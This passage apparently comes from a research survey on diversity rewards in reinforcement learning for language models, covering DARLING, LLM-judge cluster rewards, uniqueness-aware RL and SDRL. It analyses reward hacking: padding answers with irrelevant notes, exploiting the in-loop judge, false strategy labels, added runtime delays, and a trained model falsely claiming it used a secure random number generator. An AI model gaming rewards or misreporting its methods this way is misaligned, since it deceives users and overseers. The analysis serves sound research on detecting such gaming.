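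To test whether alternative approaches only had to exist or Qwen3-4B also had to be able to carry them out, the researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, to look for problems with several workable approaches. They found 30 that Qwen3-4B had failed to solve in enough different ways. On those problems, training on approaches instead of formats raised accuracy by 3.50 points (95 per cent interval −0.42 to 7.50). On problems whose alternatives Qwen3-4B could carry out, the gain was 11.69 points (7.32 to 16.06). Thirty problems are few, and they may differ from the others in other ways, but judging by the intervals, the difference between the two gains is larger than chance would be expected to produce.

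This makes the loss of coverage more worrying, because cov@16 counts only approaches that led to correct answers. When coverage falls, the model less often uses approaches that the base model could carry out at least sometimes. Alternatives of this kind helped Qwen3-4B.

However, a model may still be able to use an approach that it no longer chooses. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes never starting a valid solution from starting one but failing to finish it. It studies Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, where a program can list every valid solution and group them by their first step. If a model can still finish an approach but no longer starts it, a prompt might bring the approach back.

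*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) finds that plain-language instructions can reliably bring out strategies that a base model already has. During training, the model began to use some of these strategies more often without instructions. Instructions to use other strategies lost their effect, and the model did not use those strategies more often on its own, so a prompt may not restore everything that training removes. Giving the ready-made plans to the models trained with GRPO and DIVER would show which missing approaches they can still carry out.

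## A trained classifier of equivalent answers in place of word overlap

Word overlap, equation counts and embedding distance measure differences between texts whether or not a reader would care about them. An alternative is to train a model on pairs of answers labelled as equivalent or different, and use its predictions to score diversity. Li and colleagues do this in DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), released in September 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. They chose a small classifier over a prompted language model because a group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, and sending them all to a large model would slow training too much.

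### Labels for open-ended prompts and for mathematics

The labels for open-ended prompts come from *NoveltyBench*, the benchmark on which Li and colleagues also count distinct answers. It has 1,100 prompts that different people would answer differently, such as a request for a riddle or a car recommendation. Larger models often do worse on it. Out of ten answers, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.7 distinct ones and Llama-3.1-405B averaged 3.2. When asked for a different answer with their earlier ones kept in the conversation, three leading models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers.

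NoveltyBench labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers for functional equivalence. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. NoveltyBench trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100. An appendix reports the 71 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier, but the main text reports 79 per cent.

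That classifier accepted only 512 tokens, so Li and colleagues trained another on the same 1,000 pairs that accepts up to 8,192. Its accuracy of 78 per cent was also measured on 100 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 85 per cent.

They had no human labels for mathematics, so they collected solutions from eight models and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label whether the solutions in each pair used different strategies. A classifier trained on these labels matched them in 89 per cent of 200 held-out examples. Because the labels came from Llama rather than people, this figure does not show that the mathematics classifier is the more accurate of the two.

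The labelling prompt also sets a loose standard for difference. It instructs Llama to label two solutions as different if they differ in intermediate steps that are crucial to the solution, even if they share a general approach. By that rule, the two DIVER solutions that count the same lists but justify the count differently could qualify as two strategies.

### From pairwise verdicts to a score

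Responses that the classifier labels equivalent form a cluster, and a response's diversity score is the share of the other responses that lie outside its cluster. In one example, two of four jokes about programming play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these two scores 2/3 because two of the other three jokes lie outside its cluster, and the remaining two jokes each score 1.

A classifier may judge A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A different from C, so its pairwise verdicts don't always sort answers into consistent clusters. *NoveltyBench* goes through the answers in order, compares each with a random member of every existing cluster, and puts it in the first cluster that matches. The number of clusters can therefore depend on the order of the answers and on which members are picked. Li and colleagues do not say how DARLING resolves such conflicts.

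An n-gram score raises the reward a little for every new phrase. With the classifier, rewording doesn't raise the reward unless it changes a verdict, so gradual drift in phrasing should be rewarded less. But the reward for changing a verdict is large. If all eight responses are in one cluster, each scores 0, and a response that leaves the cluster scores 1.

### Multiplying diversity by quality

DARLING multiplies the diversity score d by the quality reward r. Suppose that five of eight rollouts solve a problem by the usual method, and a sixth uses the same method but makes a mistake. The seventh is correct by a different method, and the eighth is wrong and unlike the rest. The table compares the product of d and r with an equally weighted sum of the two. Each advantage is the reward minus the group mean, because DARLING does not divide by the standard deviation.

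| Rollout | d | r + d | r × d | Advantage, sum | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method (five) | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.29 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| Wrong, usual method with a slip | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.93 | −0.30 |
| Correct, another method | 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.79 | +0.70 |
| Wrong, unlike the rest | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.30 |

Under the sum, training discourages the unusual wrong answer much less than the common one. The product gives both wrong answers the same reward, but it also puts the common correct answer slightly below the mean reward. If all eight rollouts are wrong, the product gives them all 0 and there is no update, while the sum still favours the most unusual errors.

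The sum also depends on its weights. With a diversity weight above 1.4, it would rank the unusual wrong answer in this group above the common correct one. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that, with a summed reward based on embedding distance, raising the diversity weight from 1 to 10 reduced average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 68.0 to 5.7 per cent. Both figures were measured with the role instructions that the method uses to produce varied answers. Li and colleagues, who found a sum nearly as good as the product, put both rewards on the same scale before adding them.

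When a reward model scores quality, multiplying that score by diversity makes the weight on diversity depend on the reward model's zero point. Adding 10 to every quality score adds 10d to each reward, where d is the response's diversity score. If quality and diversity are summed instead, the added 10 has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes it. A quality check that returns 0 or 1 avoids this problem.

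However, with such a check, the product for a correct response is just d. Padding like the exam question that followed Gretchen's coins would therefore raise the reward whenever it led the classifier to separate that response from the others.

### The 4-gram reward on chat benchmarks

To test whether word overlap would work as well, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with the share of a response's 4-grams that appear in no other rollout. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used a reward model to score quality. They trained each version with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

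In the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, GPT-4o compares a model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for length on AlpacaEval and for length and formatting on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The last column gives the number of distinct answers among ten on NoveltyBench.

| Reward | Divided by s.d. | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative | Distinct answers |
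|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality only | no | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × 4-grams | yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × 4-grams | no | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × classifier | yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | no | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Without the division, the 4-gram reward and the classifier led to similar quality, each slightly ahead on one benchmark. DARLING kept the number of distinct answers near 5.28, its level before training, while the 4-gram reward reduced it by about a third. The 4-gram model still gave more distinct answers than the model trained on quality alone, so some of the new wording carried new content.

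The division mattered about as much as the choice of measure. Training with the classifier and the division yielded 3.35 distinct answers, fewer than training with 4-grams and no division. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward model's scores, which the division magnifies when the responses are about equally good.

Li and colleagues mainly compare DARLING, which omits the division, with GRPO, which includes it. DARLING leads by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 7.7 on Arena-Hard, but the lead shrinks to 2.6 and 0.7 points when GRPO also omits the division. The chat results are therefore weak evidence that rewarding diversity also improves the answers.

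### The 4-gram reward in competition mathematics

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems and checked only the final answers. The first five columns of figures are single-attempt accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | OlympiadBench | Brumo 2025 | Average | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (GRPO) | 19.5 | 7.1 | 42.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 53.4 |
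| Correctness × 4-grams | 17.4 | 7.0 | 40.0 | 25.6 | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Correctness × classifier (DARLING) | 20.1 | 10.3 | 45.5 | 31.7 | 26.9 | 61.0 |

The 4-gram reward lowered single-attempt accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, though only by 0.9 points on average. With 128 attempts, its average accuracy was slightly higher than GRPO's. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in single-attempt accuracy to the model exploiting the diversity reward with the foreign-language passages and remarks on difficulty mentioned earlier.

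In the printed excerpt, the model gives the final answer 8 to a geometry problem, then adds notes under headings. These cover the hard part of the set-up, lessons learned, similar problems to expect and a difficulty rating. The notes don't help solve the problem, but they raise the share of unique 4-grams, just as extra formulas raise DIVER's equation score.

This is the same kind of exploit as the extra questions under DQO, although the measure is different. Li and colleagues give no count of such passages and do not report how often they appear in the GRPO or DARLING models, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the 4-gram reward added.

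DARLING's advantage over GRPO is easier to interpret in mathematics than on the chat benchmarks, because dropping the division hardly changed GRPO's mathematics results. With the 14-billion-parameter model, average pass@128 rose from 60.0 to 70.2 per cent. The single-attempt gain for that model is less certain, since it is 1.9 points in the paper's text but averages 3.9 in the full results.

### Shared labels and independent checks

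NoveltyBench counts distinct answers with its own classifier, trained on the same 1,000 pairs as DARLING's classifier. The two classifiers are different models, but any quirk in the shared labels affects both DARLING's reward and the benchmark's test, which favours DARLING over the 4-gram reward and other methods that never used the labels. The benchmark's classifier also has a shorter input limit than DARLING's, so it may miss differences late in a long answer.

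The best independent evidence for DARLING is pass@k in mathematics, which does not depend on the classifier. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but OlympiadBench has 675, and the smaller model's pass@128 rose by 4 points on it, or about 27 problems. However, Lee and colleagues found that pass@k can improve without any gain in approach coverage, and they counted approaches for DQO and DIVER, not for DARLING. The mathematics results therefore show that DARLING's variation is useful, but not that it consists of new strategies.

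Li and colleagues' sample chat answers show mixed results. When prompted to pick a number between 1 and 100, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave 53 all four times. After training with DARLING, it gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, which is a real improvement. But it also added commentary around each number, and three of the four answers included a claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator, although the described set-up provides no such tool.

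Li and colleagues count such varied explanations as diversity, as they did with the wallet recommendations. Under functional equivalence, two answers of 53 with different remarks should count as the same, because a user who wants a random number gains almost nothing from the second. Li and colleagues don't report whether the classifier separated these two answers. If it did, the model received a diversity reward for repeating the same number with different commentary.

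*Forty Shades of Blue* later retrained DARLING on Qwen3-8B and measured diversity in other ways, including embedding distance and a new classifier. The classifier's training labels came from a logical entailment model, which counted two answers as the same only if each implied the other. After training on WildChat prompts, DARLING's embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.224 to 0.335, but the new classifier's diversity score fell from 0.493 to 0.480 and quality fell from 4.58 to 4.00. On three other sets of prompts, both diversity measures rose.

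A second version, trained on a different mixture of prompts, showed a larger drop in performance. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper, embedding distance rose from 0.155 to 0.541 while quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. The model's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 84.5 to 63.5 per cent.

These results call for some caution because DARLING was a baseline for a competing method. The paper reports no comparison of its classifier with human labels. It also describes testing every method's diversity with instructions such as "You are role 1", which only the competing model was trained on. Still, the fall on NoveltyBench suggests that DARLING's gains there may not hold under a classifier trained on different labels.

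The retraining lasted four passes through the data, compared with ten in the original work. No published study seems to have trained against an equivalence classifier for longer, or searched systematically for text that misleads one. Such text probably exists, because DARLING's classifier for open-ended prompts misjudges about one in five ordinary pairs of answers. Training would reinforce any misleading text that the model sampled.

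## A language-model judge as the source of the reward

A large language model can read several solutions at once and group them by strategy, using a written definition of what counts as a strategy, so a developer doesn't have to train a classifier like DARLING's. But the grouping depends heavily on that definition, and a judge that works well in evaluation may still reward the wrong things in training.

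### Judging without a definition

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare models trained with DQO against models trained on quality alone. They asked it to score each model's diversity from 0 to 1 but did not define diversity. On the general instructions in Dolly, GPT-4o-mini gave DQO 0.8 and the quality-only model 0.4. Its reasons included DQO's markdown-like formatting, lists and added commentary. On news summaries, it gave the same scores and cited DQO's more varied phrasing and structure.

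In arithmetic, DQO scored 0.5 and GRPO 0.2. GPT-4o-mini criticized the GRPO model for repeating the opening "To solve this problem, we'll break it down". It credited DQO with phrases such as "Let's denote the total number" and described DQO's solutions as using different methods, but the quoted phrases are only different ways of introducing a step. For short stories, it treated new names and professions as different premises, although it described all the characters as retired people reflecting on their past. Under NoveltyBench's rule, stories with the same plot and new names are equivalent.

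Chen and colleagues also ran a small human study. Participants saw four responses from each model to each of 18 prompts and scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly they favoured DQO as the more diverse. They scored DQO above 0.5 on 17 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 16 of those 17. Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the correlation between the published scores is only about 0.41, and it falls to 0.25 when one of the prompts is excluded.

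People and the judge therefore agreed on which model was more diverse overall, but a judge that favoured DQO every time would have done just as well. The participants rated diversity in general, and at most five of the prompts were arithmetic problems, so the study provides little evidence on whether GPT-4o-mini can recognise a change of strategy.

Evaluation judges can apply opposite rules even when their prompts are more detailed. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) tells GPT-5.4 to count differences in step order and formulas toward the diversity score. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) tells its judge to ignore wording, formatting, variable names and extra explanation, and to prefer a tie when the difference is mostly superficial. Lee and colleagues also exclude step order, so a model that only reordered its calculations could be judged more diverse under the GPT-5.4 prompt but not under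 theirs.

### Paying solutions by cluster size

Lee and colleagues tested whether the judge they had calibrated for evaluation could also supply a training reward. To save money, they replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. For each problem, this judge sorts the correct rollouts into clusters by approach. A rollout in a cluster of n solutions then earns a diversity reward under one of three formulas:

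- 1/√n
- √((1 + α) / (n + α)), a smoothed version with α = 2
- 1/n

All three versions give a reward of 1 to a solution in a cluster of its own and less to solutions in larger clusters. In the smoothed version, the reward falls more slowly as clusters grow, to allow for the small number of rollouts per problem. The table shows the total reward for eight correct solutions.

| Judge's clusters | 1/√n | Smoothed | 1/n |
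|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight | 2.83 | 4.38 | 1 |
| One of seven, one of one | 3.65 | 5.04 | 2 |
| Two of four | 4.00 | 5.66 | 2 |
| Four of two | 5.66 | 6.93 | 4 |

When each solution is weighted by 1/√n, where n is the size of its cluster, four clusters of two earn a total of 5.66, twice as much as one cluster of eight. The reward depends only on how the judge sorts the solutions, so eight solutions with the same approach also earn 5.66 if differences in presentation lead the judge to split them into four pairs.

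GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group's mean. If all eight solutions in a group are correct and the judge splits them into clusters of equal size, they all earn the same reward and produce no update. The incentive to be judged different is strongest when the judge separates one solution from the other seven, which gives that solution an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each.

All three formulas give these same advantages, because normalisation removes the size of the difference between two reward levels. On solved problems, the choice of formula therefore matters only if the judge produces clusters of three or more different sizes.

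### Two judges, two counts

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each formula in place of DIVER's diversity score. They then measured approach coverage (cov@16) with two judges. The in-loop judge was Qwen, which had also supplied the reward, and the held-out judge was GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench.

| Training | cov@16, in-loop Qwen | cov@16, held-out GPT | pass@1 | pass@32 |
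|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.031 | 2.302 | 15.19 | 60.30 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 | 27.81 | 64.44 |
| 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 | 29.71 | 65.04 |
| Smoothed | 1.786 | 1.499 | 29.43 | 64.30 |
| 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 | 29.53 | 66.22 |

According to the held-out judge, all three rewards left the model with fewer approaches than GRPO alone. Lee and colleagues report one run per reward, but chance is an unlikely explanation because all three runs were more than two standard deviations below GRPO's average over three seeds.

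A developer who used only the in-loop judge would have missed the problem, because single-attempt accuracy was higher than in the GRPO run and coverage measured with Qwen was about the same.

Under the 1/√n reward, coverage fell from the base model by 18 per cent according to Qwen and by 38 per cent according to GPT-5.2. Qwen was not simply the more lenient judge, since it counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 in both the base model and the GRPO model, but it counted more in all three models trained on its verdicts. During the 1/√n run, Qwen's count overtook GPT-5.2's within the first few steps.

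Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned the preferences of the in-loop judge, Qwen. Qwen's count of approaches held up while GPT-5.2's fell, as would be expected if the model had learned features that only Qwen treats as a new approach. Learning new approaches should have raised both counts. The exploit would have been limited, though, since even by Qwen's count only the smoothed reward clearly beat GRPO, by 0.08.

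The earlier comparison with Claude Sonnet 5 weakens the evidence from this reversal, because it contains a similar one. Claude counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 in the base model but 0.24 more in the model trained with DIVER's wording reward, although neither judge had contributed to that reward. The gap between Qwen and GPT-5.2 after training with 1/√n was about the same, at 0.23. GPT-5.2's count may therefore fall further than other judges' when a model's range of approaches narrows, whatever the cause.

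Two further measurements would help explain the reversal. Qwen could sort the solutions from the wording version of DIVER, which has similarly low coverage according to GPT-5.2 but was never trained on Qwen's judgments. If Qwen also counted more approaches than GPT-5.2 in those solutions, the reversal could be explained without exploitation. Claude could also sort the solutions from the three judge-reward models, since its published counts cover only the base model, GRPO, DQO and DIVER.

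Exploitation is a plausible explanation but is not yet proven. It is more certain that the three models failed to preserve approaches, since both judges rated all of them well below the base model.

### What the model may have exploited

Lee and colleagues give no examples of solutions that Qwen separated and GPT-5.2 merged, so it is unclear which features Qwen used. They prompt the judge to ignore differences such as notation and verification steps, but Qwen may not follow the prompt as closely as GPT-5.2 does, and they do not compare Qwen's judgments with the human labels.

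Researchers could find out by removing one feature at a time, for instance by deleting a verification step and checking whether Qwen moves the solution to another cluster. They could also train with a judge that has a known bias, such as treating every verification step as a new approach, so they would know what to look for. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injects known biases into a judge to study how they lead to exploitation during training.

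The experiment also covers only one model size and one in-loop judge. A larger model could carry out more alternative approaches, which would make it easier to earn the reward as intended, but it might also find the judge's weaknesses sooner.

Using GPT-5.2 as the judge during training looks affordable at this scale. Lee and colleagues spent about $7 to evaluate each model, which took up to 1,350 calls if every problem needed eight batches and a final pass. A training run of 100 steps with 128 problems each would need 12,800 calls, or about $66 at the same rate. The real cost would be higher, because that rate is for delayed batch processing and training needs immediate answers. The experiment would also need a different model as the held-out judge.

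### A method that rewards rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from DIVER's, report better results in *Rewarding the Rare* with a judge that sorts rollouts by strategy. Their method, uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, uses a larger model from the same family as the model in training as the judge, such as Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen2.5-7B. They prompt the judge to put solutions in different clusters only if their overall strategies are completely distinct.

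The method first computes the usual GRPO advantage from correctness alone. It then divides this advantage by a power of f, the number of rollouts in the same cluster:

advantage = (1 / f^α) × (r − μ) / σ

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the effect. Unlike in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge sorts wrong rollouts too, so f includes failed attempts at the same strategy.

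Suppose six of eight rollouts use the usual method, and three of the six are correct. The seventh uses a second method and is correct, and the eighth uses a third and is wrong. Without the weighting, correct rollouts get +1 and wrong ones get −1. With α = 1, rollouts using the usual method get +0.17 if correct and −0.17 if wrong, while the other two keep +1 and −1. The weighting favours the rare correct strategy, but it also penalises a failed attempt at a new strategy six times as heavily as a failed attempt at the usual one. This could discourage a model from trying approaches it cannot yet carry out reliably.

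When all eight rollouts are correct, the correctness advantage is zero and stays zero after division by the cluster size. Splitting clusters therefore has no benefit on solved problems, where GRPO magnifies an added diversity bonus most. On partly solved problems, a correct solution still gets a much larger advantage by leaving the common cluster, whether it differs in strategy or only in presentation.

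| | Cluster-size reward | Uniqueness-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B |
| Judge during training | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Larger model of the same family, 32B or 72B |
| Rollouts sorted | Correct only | All |
| Update when all are correct | Depends entirely on the judge | None |
| Independent strategy count | GPT-5.2 | People, on 20 problems |

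Hu, Wang and colleagues mainly report the average height of the pass@k curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems with up to 256 attempts, it was 0.335 with their method, 0.273 with GRPO and 0.302 before training. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, their method and the untrained model both scored 0.291, while GRPO scored 0.273. These scores don't depend on the judge, but they don't measure how many strategies the model used. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the 1/n reward also gave a higher pass@32 than GRPO, although the held-out judge counted fewer approaches.

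The human evaluation is more direct. For 20 AIME problems, Hu, Wang and colleagues collected published solutions and merged those with the same core plan. They then counted how many of these methods the trained model and the original instruct model each used in their correct solutions across 32 attempts. The two models used the same number of methods on 16 problems, and the trained model used more on the other 4. On one geometry problem, the original model used two of the five methods and the trained model used all five.

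This avoids both judges, but it compares the trained model only with the untrained one, so it cannot separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of ordinary training. The trained model also has more chances to show a second method if more of its 32 attempts are correct. If each of the four differences were equally likely to go either way, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Measuring cov@16 for both this method and GRPO with a held-out judge would show whether the two teams' results conflict.

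### Stronger judges and held-out tests

Rubric-based training, a related method, offers some evidence on whether a stronger judge would help. A language model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They evaluated the trained models with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which supplied the reward.

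Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and computed the weighted share that all three evaluation judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards. When they repeated the medical run with the weak judge on 14B and 32B models, the share rose about as much as with the 7B model.

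By analogy, a better judge might reduce the problem that Lee and colleagues found, but a larger model alone might not. The analogy is loose because checking one response for a stated fact differs from sorting eight solutions by strategy.

A strong judge also cannot correct a poor definition of what to reward. In the same study, even when training used the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Similarly, if the definition of diversity included step order, even an excellent judge would reward reordered steps.

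*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to look for exploitation during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses, so a developer can see when their scores diverge. The paper does not interpret the size of the gap. The same caution makes sense when judges score diversity, since Qwen's and GPT-5.2's scores already differed by 0.27 on the base model.

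The protocol also tracks the training reward to check that a remedy is not just slowing training. Coverage under GRPO keeps falling as training goes on, so a remedy that only slowed training could appear to preserve coverage. A held-out judge also becomes less independent if a developer keeps using its scores to choose methods and checkpoints.

### Several judges and human checks

Using several judges in the reward should make it harder to exploit any one of them, but the benefit depends on how the developer combines them. Averaging their rewards may not help with GRPO. Suppose eight correct solutions share an approach, and one of three judges wrongly puts one solution in a group of its own while the other two group all eight together. Averaging shrinks the difference in reward, but GRPO's normalisation restores it, so the separated solution still gets an advantage of +2.65.

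Switching to a different judge at each step would make the exploit succeed less often. However, when a judge puts all eight solutions in one cluster, their rewards are equal and there is no update, so the steps on which the exploit fails do not discourage it.

A stricter rule would count two solutions as different only if all the judges said they were. An exploit that works on only one judge would then earn no reward. But if each of three judges recognised 85 per cent of real differences and their errors were independent, all three would recognise the same difference only 61 per cent of the time, so many new approaches would also go unrewarded.

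The judges' errors may also not be independent. Mahmoud and colleagues found about seven times as many wrongly credited criteria with the weak judge as with the strong one, but both judges made each type of error in nearly the same proportions. They used their panel of three judges only for evaluation, so their results do not show how well a panel would hold up as a reward.

People could check the in-loop judge periodically by reading pairs of solutions that it has labelled as different. Random pairs would be less useful, since most would share an approach once the model has narrowed its range of approaches. If the share of labelled pairs that really differ fell from 85 to 65 per cent, samples of 100 pairs before and after would probably reveal it. The readers would need a precise definition of a different approach. They would also need larger samples for subjects like geometry, where annotators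 in the study by Lee and colleagues often disagreed.

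## Checking declared strategies against program code and execution

When a model writes a program, a developer can use the code and its execution, as well as the model's wording, to check its strategy. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models on optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes at the lowest cost. The model names a strategy, explains its reasoning and writes a Python program, which runs in an isolated environment. Their method, Strategy-Diverse Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), rewards variety in the named strategies and in the programs' running times.

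### Three strategies

The prompt offers three strategies. The model can describe the problem in equations and inequalities and pass them to Gurobi, a commercial solver. It can write an exact algorithm, such as dynamic programming or exhaustive search. Or it can use heuristic search, which improves trial solutions without guaranteeing that it will find the best one.

In one example, a museum curator wants the shortest round trip through five exhibits. One response uses Gurobi, and another tries all 24 orders from a fixed start. A third uses simulated annealing, a heuristic that keeps altering a route and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. All three find the shortest route, 310.6 metres. Because the responses use different mathematical tools, they would count as different approaches under the definition by Lee and colleagues.

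Such differences can be useful. Zhang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro to use each of the three strategies on MIPLIB-NL, a set of industrial-scale problems, and the sets of problems it solved with each strategy overlapped only partly.

### The reward for a rare strategy

A response earns half a point for including a code block and half a point for starting with exactly one valid strategy label. It earns another point if the program runs without errors. The answer earns 3 points if its relative error from the known optimum is within a millionth, and 1 point if it is only within a thousandth. A fully correct response therefore earns 5 points. The diversity reward adds at most 1 point, and only correct responses can receive it.

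Seventy per cent of the diversity reward depends on the strategy. If a share p of the N correct rollouts use a strategy, each of them earns

strategy reward = −log(p) / log(N)

The numerator is the strategy's self-information, which is larger for rarer strategies. Dividing by log(N) keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct and get no reward for running time.

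| Strategy | Rollouts | Self-information in bits | Strategy reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 5 of 8 | 0.68 | 0.23 | −0.73 |
| Heuristic search | 2 of 8 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.82 |
| Exact algorithm | 1 of 8 | 3 | 1 | +2.00 |

The advantages differ by up to 2.73 because nothing else in the reward varies. If the group also contained eight programs that ran but gave wrong answers, the largest difference between correct rollouts would shrink to 0.33.

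There are only three possible labels, so rewording an explanation or renaming variables can't create a fourth strategy. But the categories are coarse. Exhaustive search and dynamic programming are both exact algorithms, so a model that switches from one to the other earns no extra strategy reward.

### Changing only the label

Training used 16 rollouts per problem. Suppose all 16 solve a problem correctly with Gurobi. Every strategy reward is then 0. If one response had the heuristic label but the same program, its strategy reward would rise to 1, while the others' would rise to only 0.02. GRPO would give the relabelled response an advantage of +3.87.

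To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues check each label with fixed rules:

- A response with the solver label must call a solver in its code.
- A response with the heuristic label must contain at least one sign of heuristic search, such as the words "local search" or "simulated annealing", and no solver call.
- A response with the exact-algorithm label must contain no solver call, and at least as many signs of exact algorithms, such as "dynamic programming" or "shortest path", as of heuristics.

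A response that fails gets no diversity reward and does not count towards the strategy shares, but it keeps its other rewards. The Gurobi program labelled as a heuristic fails because it contains a solver call.

These checks are weaker at separating exact algorithms from heuristics, because the signs of both can come from the written explanation as well as the code. In the museum problem, a program could try all 24 orders and then run 2-opt, a heuristic that reverses parts of a route to shorten it. Trying every order already finds the shortest route, so 2-opt changes nothing, but the response contains a sign of heuristic search and no solver call. The researchers also reject a label if there is stronger evidence for another strategy. If the strength of evidence is measured by the number of keywords, the model could add more heuristic terms.

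A program that solves the problem by exhaustive search could also pass as a solver program by creating an empty Gurobi model. The paper's examples of solver calls all come from Gurobi. If the full list does too, a program that calls another solver could pass as an exact algorithm.

Failed attempts at relabelling may also go unpenalized. If 15 responses use the solver and say so, and the sixteenth falsely declares another strategy and fails the check, all 16 get a strategy reward of 0. Training then does not discourage the false label, although it would strongly reinforce a false label that passed.

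Labels can also be wrong without any incentive to cheat. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) instructed models to solve programming problems with particular algorithmic paradigms, such as simulation, and had another model label the resulting code. The labels matched the requested paradigm in 93.8 per cent of cases when it was the one the model normally used, but in only 34.7 per cent when it was not.

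Zhang and colleagues report no training run without the label checks and do not say how many responses failed them, so it is unclear how often the model would have relabelled its programs or how much the rules helped. The share of responses labelled heuristic search rose steadily during training. The researchers suggest that heuristics may become more important on large problems, but the diversity reward also favours uncommon labels, and the heuristic search label requires little evidence. Reading a sample of these programs would show how many actually used heuristic search.

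### Running time as a sign of a different method

The other 30 per cent of the diversity reward depends on running time. For each strategy, a clustering algorithm groups the logarithms of the correct programs' running times and starts a new group wherever there is a large enough gap. Programs that fit no group form a group of outliers. If a share q of the n programs using a strategy fall in one group, each of them earns

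runtime reward = −log(q) / log(n/2)

up to a maximum of 1. For example, if four solver programs take about 0.05 seconds and two take about 0.10 seconds, the first four earn 0.37 each and the other two earn 1. If all the running times fall in one group, nobody gets a runtime reward.

Different algorithms often take different amounts of time, but irrelevant code can also change how long the same algorithm takes. A program could import an unused library, pause briefly or solve the problem twice. The gap between groups is 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is natural, the running time is about 28 per cent longer, or 14 milliseconds longer for a program that takes 50 milliseconds.

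Small differences in execution time can also arise by chance. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write faster programs and found that measurement noise was one of several problems that could overwhelm a reward based on execution time. They used larger tests and a calibrated environment to make the reward signal usable. SDRL rewards unusual execution times instead of fast ones, so one of several identical programs could earn a reward because of noise.

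Zhang and colleagues tested whether SDRL had taught the model to write slow programs. On MIPLIB-NL, 90 per cent of the trained model's correct programs finished within 84.5 seconds, compared with 150.4 seconds for the base model. Timeouts were rare for both. This is good evidence against extreme delays, but small delays could still earn the reward. On the harder set of MAMO problems, the median time rose from 0.022 to 0.083 seconds. On a natural log scale, that difference is more than five times the gap between groups.

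The researchers attribute these increases to fixed overhead, such as starting Python and loading libraries. The trained model also solved more problems, and the additional ones may have been harder. Comparing its running times on the same problems with those of a model trained without the runtime reward would give a clearer answer.

### Accuracy and diversity

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different parts of the diversity reward. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, in per cent.

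| Training | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.9 | 48.7 |
| No diversity reward | 42.6 | 58.5 |
| Runtime reward only | 44.4 | 59.0 |
| Strategy reward only | 44.0 | 61.5 |
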